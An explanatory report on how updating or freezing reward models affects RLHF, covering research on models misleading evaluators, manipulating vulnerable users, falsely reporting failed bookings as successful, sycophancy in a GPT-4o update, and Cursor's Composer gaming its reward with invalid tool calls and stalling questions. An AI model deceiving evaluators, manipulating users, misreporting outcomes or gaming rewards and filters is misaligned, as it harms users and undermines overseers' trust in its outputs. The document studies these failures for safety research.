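The reward model still improved slightly on tests of human preference and correctness. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy generated the replies, and to 76.7% with an older and weaker policy. Accuracy was 76.4% after continued training on a fixed set of preference data.

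A reward model can improve somewhat by training on its own scores. It may apply its knowledge inconsistently, and training on clear cases can extend that knowledge to similar replies. The policy's replies also add information, because they reflect what the policy learned from text and human feedback before this training began. But if the reward model has learned a preference wrongly and applies it consistently, the procedure provides no evidence of the error.

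Wang and colleagues argue that policy training helps by finding replies on which the reward model is weak. Their proof assumes that raising the reward exposes the reward model's errors, which fits what is known about overoptimization. But these difficult replies must also be labeled correctly. In their experiments, keeping the policy fixed reduced the final accuracy from 77.3% to 76.5%, so some of the benefit came from the policy's changing replies.

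Small changes to the self-labelling rule made the method much less effective. When the rule used the average score of the current replies instead of the learned estimate, benchmark accuracy fell to about 69%. One likely reason is that some replies always score below the average, so the rule labels them as bad even when all the replies are good. Training the model to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest brought almost no improvement. Wang and colleagues explain that this forces the two scores apart even when the replies are equally correct, which teaches the model to respond to superficial differences.

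The updated reward model produced better policies. On Arena-Hard, the Qwen3 policy scored 31.9% before reinforcement learning and 30.2% after training against the original reward model. The score was 33.5% when the reward model was updated alongside the policy, and 33.9% when a fresh policy was trained against the updated model. The policies and the reward model were small. A language model judged the results, so they don't rule out errors that the reward model and the judge share.

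### How long a reward stays frozen

Developers can keep one reward model for the whole project, update it at every step, or choose an interval in between. Anthropic updated its reward model about once a week, while DeepMind's online method updated its model after every 64 comparisons, or about 3,100 times over 200,000 comparisons. Freezing the reward model during each run and updating it between runs protects it from the current policy only until the next update. Judges compare the policy's replies, and their choices train the next reward model, which then trains the next policy.

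The policy can have this influence without planning to. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. Suppose that 1% of a starting policy's replies contain an invented link, and that judges choose the reply with the link 60% of the time when the replies are otherwise equal. A reward model that accurately predicts these choices adds $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405, to the score of a reply with the link. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of a link by $e^{0.405/0.2}$, or about 7.6, so about 7% of its replies contain one.

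The developer then collects new labels and restarts from the same policy. The result depends on how the judges have reacted to the extra links.

| Judges' choice of the reply with a link in the second round | Replies with a link after the second round |
|---|---|
| 30%, because they have started checking links | 0.01% |
| 60%, as before | 7% |
| 70%, because they have come to expect links | 41% |

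Freezing the reward model after the first round would keep the figure at 7% in all three cases. Refreshing the model nearly eliminates the fault if judges have learned to notice it, but makes the fault much worse if the first policy has changed what judges like. If the judges haven't changed, refreshing has no effect, because the reward model already matched their preferences.

Restarting each round from the same policy also limits how far such a fault can spread. If each round continues from the previous policy and uses it as the new KL reference, the odds that a reply contains a link rise by a factor of 7.6 per round. With judges who choose the reply with a link 60% of the time in every round, the share of replies with a link goes from 7% to 37% and then to 82%. This happens even though every label is new and every reward model accurately represents the judges' preferences.

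The usual training rules do not directly reward a policy for changing its judges. Even in DeepMind's online method, the update uses a reply's current score and ignores its effect on later reward models. In this respect, the method resembles Everitt and Hutter's agent that plans as if its reward will never change. But if a reply shifts the judges in favour of similar replies, later updates will still make such replies more common.

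Longer intervals between updates leave time to look for changes in the judges' standards. Between runs, a developer can check whether the judges still agree with careful experts, or ask the judges to relabel some old comparisons. During a run, a second reward model trained on separate labels, as in Anthropic's split test, can indicate when the policy has started to exploit the first. This check won't reveal the problem if the judges behind both models have changed in the same way.

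## Manipulation when models can reach those who judge them

Updating a reward model lets a policy influence its own reward through the people who judge it. Language models have misled human evaluators and simulated users in experiments, and one widely used chatbot became noticeably more flattering after an update that drew on user ratings. In most of these cases, training exploited a weakness the judges already had, which freezing the reward model doesn't remove.

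Three problems are easy to confuse. A policy may change how people judge during its training, so that their later labels favour it. It may exploit a bias that was in the labels from the start. Or it may change what a person wants, a problem that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses.

| What happens | Example | Effect of freezing the reward |
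|---|---|---|
| Judges' standards change during training | Labellers see so many invented links that they come to expect them | Keeps the new standards out of the reward |
| The policy exploits a bias in existing labels | Labellers always preferred confident answers, so the policy sounds confident when it is wrong | Keeps the bias in the reward |
| A person's wants change | A user who asked for help with eating well comes to want fast food | Keeps the new wants out of the reward, but doesn't stop the AI from changing them |

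### More convincing but no more correct

The best evidence from real people concerns bias in fixed labels. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve competition problems.

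Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests supplied with the problem, and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because a pilot study showed that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. They set all three rewards before reinforcement learning began and describe no later retraining, so the rewards were in effect frozen.

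After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced the output.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
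| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. With the first reward model, the student evaluators' judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

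The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more believable evidence, such as statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

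No human judged the policy's outputs during training, so the policy could not have changed anyone's standards. It learned to exploit errors in a fixed reward, and new people made the same errors because the reward imitated human judgement. The Atari agents' exploits showed up as a collapse in the game score, but here a developer who read a few outputs might have thought the model had improved.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the known answers and the full sets of tests. Correctness improved, and the evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was therefore largely responsible.

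Updating the reward model with labels from the same kind of evaluator could make things worse. Suppose that five people judge each wrong answer independently, the majority decides, and each person approves with the probability in the first row of the table. The majority would approve 33% of wrong answers before training and 77% after it, so it would make fewer mistakes than a single judge before training but more afterwards. The real difference would probably be smaller, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Giving judges more time might help, but the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the policy still learned to exploit that model.

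### Learning which users to mislead

A policy has more opportunity to manipulate its judge when the judge is also the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with existing safety training, to please simulated users. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the policy on both groups, and then collected conversations with the new policy.

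They built four environments:

- Users tell a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and reward it for encouraging them.
- Users ask for help with a booking, but the booking tool always fails, and they can't see that it has failed.
- Users ask whether to try something risky for the first time.
- Users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

The starting model almost always behaved well, apart from some risky advice, but harmful behaviour appeared in all four environments within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and the adviser left out the drawbacks of risky choices. On political questions, the model agreed with even the most extreme users. The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

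Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues made only some users open to manipulation and described them in the chatbot's notes as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate harmful encouragement 9 and good advice 6, while other users rate them 2 and 7. If the policy can't tell users apart, it should always give good advice, which averages 6.98, while encouragement averages 2.14. If it can identify the vulnerable users, it gains 3 points in each of their conversations by encouraging them. This raises the average rating only from 6.98 to 7.04, which a developer would probably not notice.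 Encouragement has a higher expected rating than good advice whenever the probability that a user is vulnerable exceeds 62.5%, so a reliable clue to vulnerability lets the policy raise its ratings by targeting vulnerable users even if they are very rare.

The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In one variant, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned to target the vulnerable users faster than when the notes called them gullible. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the policy had to distinguish them by what they said next. The policy behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest.

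Hired labellers are usually harder to target, because the policy has no information about who will judge its reply. Williams and colleagues note an exception in Anthropic's 2022 project, where crowdworkers chatted with the model and could have revealed information about themselves.

### A fixed judge that the policy can still influence

The simulated users had fixed parameters and instructions, so no conversation could change how they rated the next one. Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" rather than feedback tampering, because the policy mostly exploited flaws in how users gave ratings and did not lastingly change their preferences or values.

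The environment with risky choices comes closer to tampering. When a user asked about online bingo, for example, the simulation estimated how likely they were to play given the chatbot's answer. Users who played had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The policy could therefore increase its reward by changing what the user did. Freezing a scorer stops the effects of one conversation from changing the standard in the next, but it does not prevent this kind of influence if the scorer imitates a person who reacts during the conversation.

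The experiment can't show how common such users are, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings in some situations. They also acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. Training on conversations of up to 10 turns was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. The researchers did not test slow influence over weeks of conversation, which might change a person's judgement more deeply.

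It is also unclear whether the models manipulated anyone deliberately. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often wrote out a plan to manipulate the user for that supposed benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces a reply, so this is weak evidence that the manipulation was deliberate.

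### Safeguards that failed

One safeguard was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did not reduce harmful behaviour much in the therapy environment, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the models' scores on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the safeguard had worked.

Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily, were poor detectors and often showed no change after training. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. This would be expected if the policy misbehaves only in response to cues that the tests don't contain.

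The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every environment. In the therapy and political environments, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

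Filtering affected the booking assistant differently. It stopped the policy from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception. A language model used as a filter is another fixed judge, and training favoured behaviour that got past it.

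### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It therefore presented user ratings as a likely contributor, not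 the sole cause.

A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 2 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank reply scores 0.1 higher overall. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, even though the main reward still counts for more. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

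Freezing the reward model would probably not have prevented the problem. OpenAI says that users sometimes rate agreeable responses higher, but it does not report that ChatGPT had changed users' standards during training. A reward model fitted to old ratings and then frozen would have learned the same preference. It is unclear from the accounts whether the reward based on ratings was frozen or how recent the ratings were.

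The checks before release also relied on users, who seemed to like the new version in a small trial. OpenAI's standard tests mostly looked good too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch. Users' approval is poor evidence against sycophancy because a sycophantic model is good at pleasing users. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

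### A new version every five hours

Some companies now train on user behaviour continually. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding model Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. A reinforcement learning course by Daily Dose of DS dates Cursor's description to March 2026.

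In a comparison of versions among users, the training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. At first, the training process discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor stopped the first behaviour by counting invalid tool calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

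In both cases, Composer exploited gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward. Neither case shows it deceiving users or changing their standards. Freezing the reward would have left those gaps open, and updating helped here because the developers could repair the reward once they noticed the problem.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with because they are trying to get work done. This is persuasive for failures that users notice, but the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. A user might likewise keep an edit whose bug hasn't surfaced yet, and Cursor's two published measures of user behaviour would count that edit as a success. The company's report is useful evidence that this kind of training can improve a product, but it doesn't test for errors that users miss or for changes in users'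 standards.

Companion chatbots raise more serious concerns. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They suggest this training could have contributed, but they did not examine the models involved.

Agents with access to tools have also sometimes tampered with the program that calculates their reward, which freezing the reward model's parameters does not prevent. However, Williams and colleagues note that one 2024 study found such tampering only very rarely and after a specially designed sequence of training tasks.

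### When people's wants change

So far the problem has been a reward that misjudges what people want. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where the AI satisfies a person's wishes but also changes them. They write $\theta_t$ for the person's state of mind at step $t$, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_{\theta_t}$ for the reward as judged in that state. If $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the AI's action, two possible objectives are

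$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The real-time objective scores each step by what the person wants at that moment, as a recommendation system does when it counts clicks. The initial objective scores every step by what the person wanted at the start. On one interpretation, a developer uses the initial objective when they learn a reward model from a person and then freeze it.

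In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more. Under the real-time objective, the first exposure has a reward of −100 and each later one has a reward of +100, so converting Bob increases the total reward if the AI plans at least three steps ahead. Under the initial objective, every exposure is scored by Bob's original preferences, so converting him never increases the total reward.

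But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the frozen reward favours keeping him a believer. If he later lost interest on his own, the AI would have a reason to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob would keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as he believed them.

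A frozen reward can give an AI a reason to change a person's wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. The AI has caused his wants to change, even though his new wants don't affect its reward.

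Optimizing for longer-term outcomes also has mixed effects. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage behaviour like clickbait, which gains attention now but loses trust later. In Bob's case, though, a longer horizon makes manipulation worthwhile, because the AI has time to make up for the initial loss.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either lead to undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Their examples are small and assume the developer knows exactly how a person's wants would change, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Under one objective that Carroll and colleagues propose, the AI may act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the original Bob and the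 Bob who has become a believer disagree about every exposure, so the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.
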